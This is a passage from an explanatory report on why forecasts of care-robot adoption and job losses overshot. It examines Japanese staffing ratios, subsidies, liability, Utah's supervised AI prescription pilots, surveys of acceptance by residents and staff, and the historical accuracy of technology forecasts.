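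Sharing a system among many care homes reduces each home's development costs much more than its cost of introducing the system. If a monitoring system costs 100 million yen to develop, no single care home could justify building it, but 1,000 homes could share the cost at 100,000 yen each. If each home has to give 40 carers three hours of training at 2,000 yen an hour, the training will cost it 240,000 yen in staff time, however many other homes buy the system.

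## Do regulation and payment slow adoption or drive it?

A government can set minimum staffing levels for care homes, require robots to pass safety tests, allow only qualified people to do tasks such as prescribing, or decide who pays for a machine. Each of these measures can stop a working machine from spreading or from saving labour, but they can also lead workplaces to buy a product they would not otherwise have bought.

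### Staffing ratios in Japan

A staffing ratio is a legal minimum number of staff for a given number of residents. Japan's main types of care home must have at least one full-time-equivalent care worker or nurse for every three residents. Suppose a home with 60 residents employs the minimum of 20 full-time workers, and new equipment saves a tenth of their time. The home gains the equivalent of two workers' time, but it must still employ 20, so its wage bill stays the same.

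SOMPO Care, a large care operator, asked the government in December 2021 to lower the minimum staffing level, according to *高齢者施設における人員配置基準の特例的な柔軟化に関する検討状況* (2023), a briefing by the secretariat of Japan's regulatory reform council. Since 2024, private care homes that use several technologies and divide up their work suitably have needed only 0.9 workers instead of one for every three residents. A home with 60 residents could employ 18 workers instead of 20.

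To qualify, a home has to test its new way of working for at least three months with the normal number of staff. It must then show that residents' wellbeing has not worsened, that care workers' total hours and overtime have fallen, that their stress has not risen, and that they spend a larger share of their time on direct care. The health ministry also requires it to repeat these checks every year. Under wording proposed in the ministry's *第233回介護給付費分科会でのご意見を踏まえた審議報告記載事項の見直し案*, a home cannot staff below the level it reports after its trial, even if the general minimum is lower.

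Very few homes have used the exception. The ministry knew of nine at the end of November 2025 and 27 by mid-January 2026, about 0.4% of the roughly 6,500 that could apply. Its data for the 2024 financial year cover only eight, where staff worked an average of 1.3 hours of overtime a month, compared with 4.8 hours at providers claiming the basic fee supplement for technology. The lower figure is encouraging, but homes have to cut overtime to qualify, so it doesn't prove that having fewer staff is harmless.

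### Was the ratio holding homes back?

If the ratio were the main obstacle, most homes would employ the legal minimum. The ministry's averages for 2023 show that they employ more.

| | Residents per worker | Workers for 60 residents |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum under the 2024 exception | 3.3 | 18 |
| Normal legal minimum | 3.0 | 20 |
| Private care homes, average | 2.6 | 23 |
| Rehabilitation-focused care homes, average | 2.2 | 27 |
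| Special nursing homes, average | 2.0 | 30 |

An average private care home could therefore lose three of its 23 workers without breaking the normal rule. Some of the extra staff in special nursing homes are required, because homes divided into small living units must also staff each one. But most homes probably employ more than the minimum because they need the staff. If the minimum of 20 people each worked 40 hours a week, an average of fewer than five would be on duty at any time to look after 60 residents.

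The ratio does matter for some homes. In the 2024 financial year, the ministry followed nine private care homes that were reorganising their work around technology. Eight ended up with more residents per worker, and four went past 3.0, which the normal rule would not have allowed. The highest figure was 3.14, below the new limit of 3.3. These changes were not necessarily planned staff cuts. A special nursing home in the same project went from 2.7 to 3.0 residents per worker, but staff had resigned or taken leave during the trial.

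In its 2025 survey, the health ministry asked 479 private care homes why they had not used the exception. About 39% said it was difficult to use several technologies at once, and 27% said it was difficult to prove the benefits. And 38% were not considering the lower staffing level at all, so the ratio was not why those homes kept their staff.

Night shifts have separate staffing minimums, which Japan relaxed in 2021 for some nursing homes with sensors at every bed. Yet only 3.3% of the providers using monitoring sensors had cut their night staff. Some of the others may already have been at the legal minimum, which the survey did not ask about, and most did not have enough sensors to watch every resident. But a quarter of the sensor users had not changed their night rounds, although no staffing ratio prevented them from doing so. The ratio therefore probably wasn't the main limit on most homes,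 but it did limit the few that had reorganised furthest.

### The American rule that never took effect

The United States tried to introduce a much stricter minimum than Japan's. In 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that pays for much of the country's nursing-home care, ordered homes to provide at least 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day. Japan's ratio works out at about 1.9 hours, assuming full-time staff work 40 hours a week. The agency expected almost four-fifths of homes to need more staff. Machines did not count towards the hours, so a home short of staff would still have had to hire even if it bought a lifting robot.

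A federal judge in Texas struck down the main requirements in April 2025. That July, Congress blocked enforcement until 2034, and in December the agency repealed the rule. The hours requirement never took effect. Anyone who had predicted that it would cause a wave of hiring would have been wrong for political reasons unrelated to technology.

The United States has never enforced a national minimum of staff hours per nursing home resident, yet it had about as many nursing assistants in 2024 as in 2013. This suggests that abolishing a staffing ratio would not by itself bring robots into nursing homes. The evidence is weak, though, because homes must still employ enough staff to meet residents' needs, many states set their own minimums, and pay and the number of residents also affect employment.

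### Safety standards and liability

A robot that touches people needs more testing than one that carries laundry. ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, was first published in 2014. It covers robots that fetch things, support a person's movement or carry someone. The standard requires makers to identify ways the robot could hurt people, such as crushing a hand, tipping over or moving unexpectedly, then reduce those risks by changing the design, adding protective features and warning users.

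The standard is voluntary in most places, though buyers and funders can insist on it. Panasonic met it in 2014 with Resyone, a bed that turns into a wheelchair, but certification has not led to large sales of such machines. It also can't explain why transfer aids already on sale end up in storage. Testing probably has more effect before a product exists, by encouraging companies to make something easier, as most did in the Japanese economy ministry's 2018–2020 programme.

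Medical approval is a stricter barrier, but getting it doesn't guarantee a market. Securities Daily's *养老机器人谁来买单？* (2026) describes a Chinese exoskeleton (a powered frame that helps people walk) that is certified as a medical device. It costs well over 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), and its buyers are mainly rehabilitation and care institutions.

Liability could also discourage companies from selling robots that lift people. Suppose one lift in 100,000 causes a serious injury, each injury costs 5 million yen in compensation, and a robot does 40 lifts a day. The expected compensation is 730,000 yen a year, more than the average price Japanese providers pay for a transfer aid. Lifting by hand injures people too, but the care home or its insurer normally pays. If the law requires the manufacturer to pay instead, the manufacturer has to charge for that risk, even if the robot is safer than a carer.

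Liability rules are clearer in some places than others. The European Union's revised product liability directive explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. A November 2026 commentary in the overseas edition of People's Daily, *给“机器人进家”多点耐心*, argues that China still needs to settle who is responsible when a home robot fails to report a fall or delays help by misjudging a situation. It suggests insuring rented robots as one way to reduce the cost of trying them.

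The people who use the machines mostly complain about things other than liability. Guangming Daily reported in *从能用到好用，养老机器人还要迈几道坎* (2026) that one Chinese care home's fall detector raised so many false alarms that staff made a dozen unnecessary visits a night, until someone unplugged it. A Beijing community service had put away a voice robot because it could not afford the continual upgrades. In Japan, only 15.6% of providers with no care technology gave safety worries as a reason for not having it, far fewer than cited cost. But these complaints are about products already on sale, so we can't tell from them how many companies gave up on a robot because of liability.

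### Prescriptions in Utah

Some rules block automation outright, however accurate the software is. If only a doctor or another licensed professional may prescribe a medicine, software cannot legally do so alone. In 2026 Utah made exceptions under a state scheme that can relax rules for supervised trials of AI. In the first pilot, software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for people with chronic conditions. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software can renew prescriptions in that class without advance approval.

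Another pilot began in October, when software from Nolla Health started issuing new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) that the software can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions after the prescriptions are issued, and after that checks a weekly sample.

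These stages limit the harm while the state collects evidence, but a sample of 500 patients can rule out only fairly common errors. If physicians found no serious mistakes among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level, and after 500 it could be as high as about 0.6%. A rate of 0.6% may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would be far too high for drugs that can kill.

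Staged checks also delay any saving in labour, because a doctor who approves every prescription still has to consider each case. A forecast about such software therefore has to allow time to change the law and then complete the checks. If the software missed its forecast date, the rule would explain the delay, because no clinic could have avoided it by spending more.

### Who pays for the machine?

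Germany gave people who receive care at home a right to digital care applications in 2021. These are apps and online services that might guide exercises to prevent falls or help relatives organise care. Long-term care insurance would pay up to €50 a month. Companies could apply for approval from late 2022, but the regulator had not listed any products by mid-2025.

Germany already had a similar scheme for health apps, which by then had listed more than 50. Health apps can be listed provisionally while the company gathers evidence, and their makers can often charge several hundred euros for three months. Makers of care apps had to prove a benefit first and then accept the low ceiling. An app with 1,000 users would have earned at most €600,000 a year, and the company would have had to recover the cost of its studies from that. Patients gained little from the right to reimbursement because no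 company thought it worth supplying a product. The government has simplified the procedure from 2026.

Japan offers care providers much more money. The health ministry's 22 billion yen programme in the 2025 supplementary budget includes grants covering four-fifths of the cost of care technology. Since 2024, residential and overnight services have also been able to claim a monthly fee supplement. They receive about 100 yen per resident if they use at least one of sensors, staff headsets or record software. They receive about 1,000 yen if they have sensors in every room, a headset for every care worker and record software, and can provide evidence that the changes have worked.

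With the grant, the home in the earlier example would pay 2.5 million yen for sensors for 50 beds, instead of 12.5 million. The higher supplement would bring in 600,000 yen a year and the lower one 60,000, while the sensors' assumed running cost is 625,000. With the grant and the higher supplement, the home would recover its 2.5 million in about four years if it turned every saved minute into lower pay costs, worth 620,000 yen a year. Without support, it would never recover its money, even with those savings. It would also never recover its 2.5 million if it received the grant and the higher supplement but kept paying for the same hours.

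In August 2025, 22.1% of eligible services claimed the lower supplement and 2.7% claimed the higher one. Of the providers that claimed only the lower rate, 61.6% said it was hard to buy sensors for everyone, and 37.8% said the work required was too much for the money. About 36% objected to the surveys they would have to conduct. Providers therefore have to do extra work before they can receive a payment meant to reward them for saving time.

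The study of Japanese nursing homes in 2017 found that subsidies lead homes to buy machines. Subsidies work less well where providers see nothing they want to buy. Among providers with no technology, this was the most common reason for never having applied for a grant. Of these providers, 22.5% did not know enough about the grants, while only 11.0% said the grants were too small.

The size of the subsidy relative to the price matters too. Xi'an pays 20% of the price of walking equipment, including exoskeletons, up to 2,000 yuan. According to Securities Daily, some home exoskeletons now cost about 6,000 yuan, so the subsidy could make a noticeable difference to a family. But it would cover less than 2% of the medical model's price.

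### The system that providers were paid to join

The strongest evidence that payment rules can drive adoption comes from Japan's online system for exchanging care plans. A licence used to cost 21,000 yen a year. The government made it free from June 2025, and the share of providers with a licence rose from 5.3% in May to 9.3% in November. The share grew faster than before, but still by an average of less than one percentage point a month.

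In December, the ministry publicised a grant for pay rises. To get the extra payment for improving productivity, home-care and day services, among others, had to join the system. The share with a licence then rose by about seven percentage points a month, reaching 45.1% at the end of May 2026. The health ministry put it at 48.5% on 21 June.

From June, the 2026 revision of care fees provides an extra 7,000 yen a month for each care worker at providers that improve productivity or work together. For a provider with ten care workers, that is 840,000 yen a year, much more than the old licence fee. A provider that didn't join could find it hard to match its competitors' wages.

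The system is useful to a provider only if the organisations it deals with have also joined, which no provider can bring about alone. The condition helped with this too. The ministry cites an estimate that replacing paper entirely would save a provider about 34 hours a month. A provider can expect to save less than two of those hours if 5.3% of its partners have joined, and more than 16 if 48.5% have. Once enough providers have joined for the money, the time saved gives others a reason to join.

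Some providers may have taken out a licence only for the payment. The ministry has tried to prevent this by requiring evidence of data exchange under the new fees. But the government could not expect the same success from paying care homes to own lifting robots, because a home could buy one for the payment and leave it unused. A robot needs storage space and has to hold residents who may be frightened, whereas a provider that takes up software for the money can start using it fairly easily.

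### When a rule is an excuse

A rule explains a missed forecast if adoption would have been much higher without it. The best evidence is how adoption changes when the rule does. Utah's software could not prescribe alone until the state allowed it, and Japanese providers rushed to join the data system once their workers' pay depended on it. But after Japan relaxed its staffing ratio, only 27 homes had responded by early 2026. More may follow, since the conditions were demanding and the exception was still new. However, most homes already had more staff than the old rule required, so the ratio is a weak explanation for why forecasts of large job losses were wrong.

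Forecasters are also responsible for knowing the law. Japan's ratio of one worker to three care-home residents dates from 2000, so any later forecast that robots would halve the staff depended on the government changing that ratio. If the government didn't, the rule might explain why the jobs survived, but it wouldn't excuse the forecast. Forecasters have a much better excuse when a new law or an unexpected court ruling keeps the jobs in place.

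The staffing ratio could become a serious limit if machines improve. If Japan's 33.2% efficiency target for 2040 means a third more residents per worker, special nursing homes would go from 2.0 residents per worker to about 2.7, which the current minimum allows. Private care homes would go from 2.6 to about 3.5, which would be illegal even under the exception. The regulatory reform council wants to promote wider use of that exception, but private homes could not reach the target unless the government also lowered the minimum again.

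## Do patients, residents and staff refuse the machines?

Even a legal, affordable machine will not spread if the people around it refuse to use it. In Japan, few care providers give reluctance as a reason for not buying technology, and most older people in a recent study preferred a nursing home that uses robots. Many people nevertheless believe that refusal has kept care robots from spreading. Many survey respondents dislike the idea of a robot carer, and Chiba University, announcing research on robots for home care, wrote that their social acceptance "remains an issue". Distrust seems to matter more after the purchase, when staff have to rely on a machine enough to change how they work.

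People can refuse a machine by telling an interviewer they don't want it, by choosing a home without robots when each option has a price, or by leaving it unused in a cupboard. Residents, families and staff may disagree. A daughter may want a camera in her mother's bedroom, while her mother hates the idea and the night nurse doubts that it works.

### Opinions about imaginary robots

In 2012 the European Commission's polling programme, Eurobarometer, asked nearly 27,000 people about robots. About 70% had a positive view of robots in general, but 60% wanted to ban them from caring for children, older people and disabled people. The question combined these groups, so anyone who objected only to robots caring for children could also count as an opponent of robots in nursing homes.

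In 2017 the Pew Research Center asked about 4,100 American adults to imagine a robot that could look after an older person at home around the clock, doing chores, giving out medicines, calling for help and holding a conversation. Most (59%) would not want one for themselves or a relative, but 41% would. Selling to even a tenth of the interested households would have made a very large business. Nobody could buy such a robot, though, so the answers are weak evidence of why real machines sold badly.

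Attitudes also vary between countries. In an international survey of older people, their families and carers, 77.1% of Japanese respondents were willing to use care robots, compared with 70.3% in Ireland and 52.8% in Finland, according to Aged Care Guide. Robotics 24/7's *Care Robot Acceptance Tied to Ethical Perceptions, Report University Researchers* appears to describe the same study, and in it the Chiba researcher Sayuri Suwa recommends involving future users in designing the robots. Coco and colleagues, cited in *Assessing the Acceptability of a Humanoid Robot for Alzheimer's Disease* (2021), found that Japanese care staff rated robots as more useful than Finnish care staff did, and that more Finnish staff feared their introduction.

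Researchers disagree about which kinds of help people will accept from robots. Ajaykumar and Huang (2023), in *Older Adults' Task Preferences for Robot Assistance in the Home*, interviewed older Americans where they lived. The interviewees preferred physical help to social support and wanted to stay in control of the robot. But *Between Fear and Trust* (2022) cites studies in which older people were less willing to let a robot bathe them than to let it remind them of things or talk to them. Both findings can be true, because physical help also includes tasks like fetching a heavy box, which most people would find much less intimate than a bath.

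The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports on a small survey by Korea's Kyung Hee University of 104 people aged 65 and over. Their most common concern was that the robots would be hard to use (41.3%), followed by robots touching their bodies (31.7%) and fewer visits from people (29.8%). The university also surveyed 115 nursing-home workers, who rated moving residents as their heaviest burden and most wanted machines to help with it. But at Sakura, the Japanese home Wright studied, many staff still wanted to lift residents by hand, even though most had back pain.

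### Choosing between two nursing homes

A choice between specific options is better evidence than a general opinion, because people have to consider what they would get instead of the robot. The economist Bertrand Achou and colleagues gave 4,314 Japanese people aged 55 to 75 such a choice in an internet survey, according to the summary quoted by Cowen (2026), in *Do the elderly prefer robotic care?*

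Each respondent chose between two nursing homes that were identical except for the technology. In one, people provided all the care. In the other, robots and digital tools provided a substantial share of one kind of care, and people did the rest. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent one of three kinds: communication, monitoring or help with moving about. The three groups should therefore have similar ages, incomes and attitudes on average, so a difference in their answers probably reflects the kind of care.

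Of the respondents, 65% preferred the home with robots and digital tools. Acceptance was highest for help with moving, lower for monitoring and lowest for communication. On average, respondents were willing to pay 8% more than the typical nursing-home fee for the home with technology. Those who already knew about care robots were more accepting. Information may have reassured them, but people who like robots also read more about them.

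Suppose a home with 50 residents charges each of them 150,000 yen a month. An extra 8%, or 12,000 yen per resident, would bring in 7.2 million yen a year, more than ten times the wages that bed sensors saved in the earlier example. Sensors costing 12.5 million yen would then pay for themselves in about two years, even if they saved no paid staff time. But a home may be unable to charge the extra, because the government sets the price of care. The respondents' payments were also hypothetical, and they were considering a home where technology did much more than a bed sensor does.

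The experiment has other limits. Many 60-year-olds are decades away from needing a nursing home and may feel differently when they are frail and a machine is about to lift them. Internet surveys also miss people who avoid computers. The home with technology offered both robots and digital tools, so a respondent could have liked one and disliked the other.

### Preferences and actual use

Japanese care homes mostly have sensors, although residents would prefer machines that help people move, so residents' preferences do not decide which machines spread. Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 8,955 care providers by the Care Work Foundation, a Japanese public body. Among residential homes, 66.7% used bed sensors every day and 9.1% used transfer aids. Across all types of service, 1.0% used robots that talk to residents.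 The health ministry also found higher adoption of sensors (47.2%) than of transfer aids (15.8%) that autumn. Its figures presumably differ because the two surveys grouped services differently and asked different questions.

Communication robots are both unpopular and rare, so dislike may be part of the reason they failed to spread. Transfer aids are also rare, but residents' distrust is a poor explanation because help with moving was the most popular use of technology in Achou's experiment. Japan also offers larger subsidies for them. According to Actu Alt Plus, the limit is 1 million yen for each transfer or bathing robot, compared with 300,000 yen for other devices.

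### Reluctance among care providers

The health ministry's 2025 survey is the best evidence on whether reluctance prevents providers from buying or using technology. The table gives the share of each group that reported reluctance as a reason or a problem.

| Providers asked | Number | Form of reluctance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with no care technology | 1,292 | A reason for having none | 8.0% |
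| Users of monitors | 2,705 | A problem when introducing them | 5.5% |
| Users of transfer or mobility aids | 126 | A problem when introducing them | 19.8% |
| Users of monitors with unchanged night rounds | 677 | Staff reluctance to change the rounds | 24.4% |
| Services that work in clients' own homes | 1,664 | Staff unwilling to use technology there | 14.6% |
| Services that work in clients' own homes | 1,664 | Difficulty getting clients or families to agree | 30.8% |

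Only 8.0% of providers without technology gave reluctance as a reason for not having it, while 67.9% gave the purchase cost. Some distrust may be hidden in other answers, such as worries about safety, which 15.6% gave. But fewer than a quarter of these providers gave either reluctance or safety as a reason.

The 8.0% figure has two weaknesses. Managers usually answer such surveys, and they may not know, or may prefer not to say, what their staff and residents think. The question also went only to providers with no technology at all, so the figure would leave out a home that had bought record-keeping software but whose carers refused to consider a lifting robot.

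In the survey of users, one in five providers using transfer or mobility aids had met reluctance, almost four times the rate for monitors. That fits the idea that people are warier of machines that hold a resident. But refusal was not the main reason providers gave up the machines. The health ministry found that they most often stopped using transfer aids, toileting aids and communication devices because the devices had not had the expected effect. They most often stopped using monitors and bathing aids because the residents who needed them were no longer there. Refusal by staff was the most common reason for abandoning record software, but only 10 of the 3,803 buyers had done so.

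Residents and families rarely seem to object to monitors. Of the 2,273 providers that had explained the monitors to residents and families, 96.7% reported that both groups had largely accepted them, and only 12 reported that they had not. These reports are limited evidence of consent, because a family that has struggled to find a place may not feel free to complain, and a resident with severe dementia may not understand the explanation. The figures also leave out the 11.5% of providers using monitors that had not explained them.

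### How attitudes change with use

People often become more accepting of robots once they have used one. *Between Fear and Trust* cites research in which direct experience reduced older people's mixed feelings, and in which people appreciated a robot more when it had a regular use in their day. Familiarity may explain this, but selection may too, because people who hate a robot stop using it and drop out of later surveys.

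Japanese providers' answers have the same problem, because those that had given up on the machines were not asked. Among providers still using transfer or mobility aids, about 94% said the machines had reduced physical strain on staff. Their answers on timing are more useful. About half had needed at least three months to notice benefits, so a six-week trial like Sakura's could end before the benefits appear, while staff are still sceptical.

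Robots do not appear to drive staff away. Eggleston and colleagues found that robots made it easier for Japanese nursing homes to keep staff, although the size of the effect was very uncertain. Carers could dislike a machine without resigning over it, but widespread, intense hostility would probably have made staff harder to keep.

### What nurses and unions object to

Organised opposition is stronger in American hospitals. In April 2024 nurses protested outside a Kaiser Permanente hospital in San Francisco against the use of AI in patient care. National Nurses United, the country's largest nurses' union, surveyed more than 2,300 nurses that year, and 60% did not trust their employers to put patient safety first when introducing AI. The union is campaigning against the technology and most of the respondents were its members, so the percentage may not represent all nurses. The nurses who object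 fear that managers will use software to justify employing fewer nurses or to overrule a nurse who can see that a patient is getting worse.

Staff who object to the machines distrust their employer as much as the technology, and a more accurate program would not remove that distrust. A nurse may welcome software that warns her about an infection but oppose it when it decides how many patients she looks after.

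Unions also bargain over the consequences of automation without trying to stop it. In 2023 the Culinary Workers Union in Las Vegas won severance pay of $2,000 per year of service for hotel workers who lose their jobs to technology. The agreement lets hotels buy machines but makes it more expensive to cut jobs. At the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, union pressure saved 45 jobs after the bank had introduced its voice bot. Staff opposition can therefore prevent predicted job losses even when employers adopt the technology as forecast.

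### Where trust matters more

People have to trust a machine more when it acts alone, but most care machines in Japan work with a carer nearby. Pew found that nearly half of Americans would feel better about a robot carer if a person could monitor it remotely. In the ministry's survey, 15.1% of providers with transfer or mobility aids reported worry or resistance about replacing two carers with one carer and a machine. Carers who skip a night round also have to trust the sensor to detect any problem.

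Some staff reluctance may be a sound judgement about the machine. A carer who relies on a faulty sensor could find an injured resident hours too late, and will probably have to explain it to the family. Of the providers that had not changed their night rounds, 58.1% said residents' conditions did not allow it, more than twice the share that cited staff reluctance.

Data collection is another reason for distrust. In 2025, Chiba University published a survey of 1,122 actual or potential users of home-care robots and 83 developers. About 80% of users would share information such as vital signs and voice recordings with health professionals for research, but only 40–50% would share it with robot companies. Developers' main concerns were safety and privacy. A company that needs recordings from people's homes to improve its robot could lose half its potential volunteers, even if they are happy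 to use the robot.

Care homes can reduce this concern in several ways. In the ministry's survey, 43.3% of providers using monitors had chosen equipment that protects privacy, for example by showing a silhouette instead of a picture. Far fewer had limited which staff could see the data (14.1%) or set a time limit for keeping it (9.0%).

Trust is probably a bigger obstacle in private homes, where clients can refuse more easily. Nearly a third of services working there had difficulty getting clients or families to agree to technology. But 59.9% of these services said clients had no internet connection, and 41.6% said clients' homes were unsuitable, so for many services consent alone would not have been enough.

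### How much trust could have changed

The 8.0% figure gives a rough idea of how much reluctance reduces adoption. In the ministry's main sample, 35.5% of providers had no listed technology. If 8.0% of them had bought something, the share with any device would have risen from 61.8% to about 65%. Even that increase assumes reluctance was their only obstacle, although providers could give several reasons.

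Reluctance probably matters more for transfer aids. If it stopped one in five homes that would otherwise have bought them, about 20% of residential and overnight services would have had transfer aids in 2025 without it, instead of 15.8%. If reluctance reduced sales of all the equipment on the 2015 list by a fifth, sales in 2024 would have been about 45 billion yen without it, still below the government's target of 50 billion for 2020.

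More trust would not have led to many job cuts either. Of the providers using monitors, 25% left night rounds unchanged, including 6% where staff reluctance was a reason. If that 6% had changed their rounds, 19% would still have left theirs as they were. Many providers whose staff trusted the sensors enough to make fewer rounds still employed the same number of people at night.

These estimates apply to Japan, where people seem relatively open to care robots. Distrust could have a larger effect in Finland, but more than half the respondents there were willing to use a care robot. Finnish reluctance might eventually limit how far robots spread, but it would not explain why a product had reached only a tenth of its possible users.

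## Is the overshoot a real pattern or a selection of failures?

People remember the robot hotel that removed half its robots, and the professor who wanted hospitals to stop training radiologists. They rarely remember forecasts that came true, because a correct forecast soon looks like common sense. A list of famous failures therefore can't show how often forecasters fail, since a critic could list 100 failures even if 900 other forecasts had come true.

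Publicity makes the problem worse. Suppose ten researchers forecast the share of care homes that will have a robot in ten years, and their answers range from 5% to 45% with an average of 20%. If the true figure turns out to be 20%, the group had no bias. But newspapers will probably have quoted the 45% forecast, so the one people remember was more than double the true figure.

A fair test requires forecasts that are specific enough to check and that were chosen without regard to how they turned out. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a review of forecasts that meet the first condition.

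### Fifty years of Japanese expert surveys

Japan has an unusually long series of forecasts that meet this condition. About every five years since 1971, a government survey has asked experts when particular technologies will arrive over the next 30 years. It uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions at least twice and see a summary of everyone's answers in between. The median answer becomes the forecast. The organisers publish the full list of topics, so nobody can later leave out the forecasts that turned out wrong.

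In 2009, expert panels judged that around 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had come about, fully or partly (Yokoo, 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*). The Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research body, later scored 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys and also reported a rate of about 70% (*未来科学技術の実現状況調査*, 2023).

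Most of that record is partial success. The institute's earlier study, *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), reports the status of the topics about 20 years after each survey.

| Survey | Topics | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

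The experts had expected some topics to take longer than 20 years, so the third column is not a simple hit rate. Short-term forecasts made up about 24% of the topics in the first survey and less than 2% in the fifth, so the later lists were harder, and the column's decline does not prove that experts got worse.

However, "partly realised" can be a very generous grade. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the 1992 survey that the panels considered more than five years ahead of schedule, and all 13 were only partly realised. One was that humanity would bring the Earth's heat budget into balance. The experts had expected this in 2016, and the panels graded it as partly realised in 2009.

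The panels did not compare the expected years with the actual ones, because it is often hard to establish exactly when a technology arrived. So the 70% doesn't show whether experts usually expect things too early or too late. Yokoo gives examples of both. Of the topics that experts had expected to arrive after the 20-year check, 20–30% had already arrived at least partly. In 1997 experts expected the cloning of farm animals from body cells in 2015, but scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep just after the experts had answered. In 1977 experts expected that by 1993 there would be a way to stop cancer from spreading. In later surveys they moved the date to about 2000, then the mid-2000s, then about 2010. By the 2009 survey they expected general clinical use in 2032.

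Health care was among the more successful fields, but Yokoo scores the field as a whole, so the result provides little evidence about care robots. Most topics also concern whether a technology will be developed or put to practical use. Only 19–31% of topics in each survey were about widespread use, and the institute notes that these are hard to score because they depend on social conditions. Panels often chose "partly realised".

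A topic from the ninth survey (2010) illustrates the difficulty. Experts expected that by 2017 it would be technically possible to provide older people in isolated areas with remote consultations, health monitoring and home delivery of medicines, and that these services would be in use by 2020. Japan relaxed its rules on remote consultations in 2020 because of the pandemic, and a year later about 15% of medical institutions offered them by telephone or video. A panel could reasonably call that forecast partly realised, even though a company that had relied on widespread use by 2020 would have been in trouble.

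### Are technology forecasts too optimistic in general?

The evidence from American reviews is mixed. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel of technologists and futurists to score the list. The panel rated fewer than half of the forecasts as good and timely, so Kahn and Wiener were clearly overconfident. But it rated about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication as correct, so the overconfidence was mostly in other fields.

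*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) is the best evidence against a general pattern of optimism. The researchers found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the time a development would take as to underestimate it. Forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than others, but the researchers could not explain why from their data.

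Comparisons of expected and actual dates have limits as evidence about care homes and shops. They tend to miss the longest delays, because an event that still hasn't happened has no final timing error. A forecast that a robot will perform some task also differs from a forecast that half of all care homes will buy one. Lifting robots have existed since at least 2009, so a forecaster who predicted only their invention could have been right.

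Fye and colleagues also found that quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and that short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

### Forecasts of robot sales

Long-range forecasts for home and service robots have been far too high. At the start of the century, the Japan Robot Association, an industry body, forecast that the market for robots in daily life would reach 1.5 trillion yen in 2010 and 4.1 trillion in 2025. *ロボット技術の研究開発動向* (Komatsu, 2003) put the household robot market at about 5 billion yen a year. To meet the 2010 forecast, that market would have had to grow about 300-fold in seven years, more than doubling every year.

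Japan's market came nowhere near that forecast. The International Federation of Robotics put worldwide sales of household and personal robots at $5.7 billion in 2019, or roughly 620 billion yen. The association's forecast for Japan alone in 2010 was more than twice that. The two organisations may define the category differently, but that could hardly explain such a gap.

Komatsu's article also provides a sample of 13 robots meant to support people in daily life, from research projects to machines already on sale. They include a feeding arm, a robot guide dog, a walking trainer, Sony's robot dog Aibo, Honda's humanoid Asimo, the robot seal Paro and the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Komatsu chose them as examples of current development, not for their chances of success, and he could not have known which would succeed. Only the Roomba became a mass-market product. Sony stopped making Aibo in 2006 and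 brought it back in 2018.

Short-range forecasts have done better. In the 2020 edition of its report, the International Federation of Robotics projected sales of professional service robots, the kind that businesses and hospitals buy, for the next three years. The table compares those projections, as reproduced by the machine-industry institute, with the figures the federation announced a year after each date.

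| Year | Projected sales | Projected growth | Announced sales | Announced growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 240,000 | 38% | 132,000 | 41% |
| 2021 | 322,000 | 34% | 121,000 | 37% |
| 2022 | 422,000 | 31% | 158,000 | 48% |

The federation's projection for 2022 was more than two and a half times too high in number of robots, but its projected growth was too low every year. The federation had revised its past totals, as it had with its figures for 2018, and it calculates growth from the revised totals. That is why it could announce growth of 37% even though its announced figures fell from 132,000 to 121,000. Growth is therefore the fairer test, and by that test the federation did not overshoot. The apparent overshoot in sales came mostly from a change in counting.

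### Forecasts that were right or too low

Some machines and services have spread as fast as forecasters expected, or faster. Robot vacuum cleaners are the clearest example. In 2003 some models cost well over 100,000 yen in Japan. Komatsu expected sales to expand rapidly if prices fell, because people would buy the machines for their usefulness rather than their novelty. By 2019 manufacturers were selling more than 16 million a year. Robot vacuums do one job on a flat floor, and missing a corner doesn't hurt anyone. Komatsu's forecast was easier to get right than the association's because he gave no date or figure.

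Surgical robots have also spread widely. American regulators approved the da Vinci system in 2000, and surgeons used it for more than 2.6 million operations in 2024. In a study of Michigan hospitals, surgeons used a robot in 1.8% of common general operations in 2012 and 15.1% in 2018. Robots can therefore succeed in hospitals and in contact with a patient's body. But a surgeon controls every movement, so the robots' success has not reduced the need for surgeons.

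Video consultations spread suddenly in 2020. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, paid for 52.7 million remote consultations that year, up from about 840,000 in 2019. The technology had hardly changed, but patients were afraid of infection and the government had relaxed the rules on who could have a remote consultation and where. A forecast based on the earlier trend would have underestimated use in 2020 by a factor of dozens. Use later fell but stayed well above the 2019 level.

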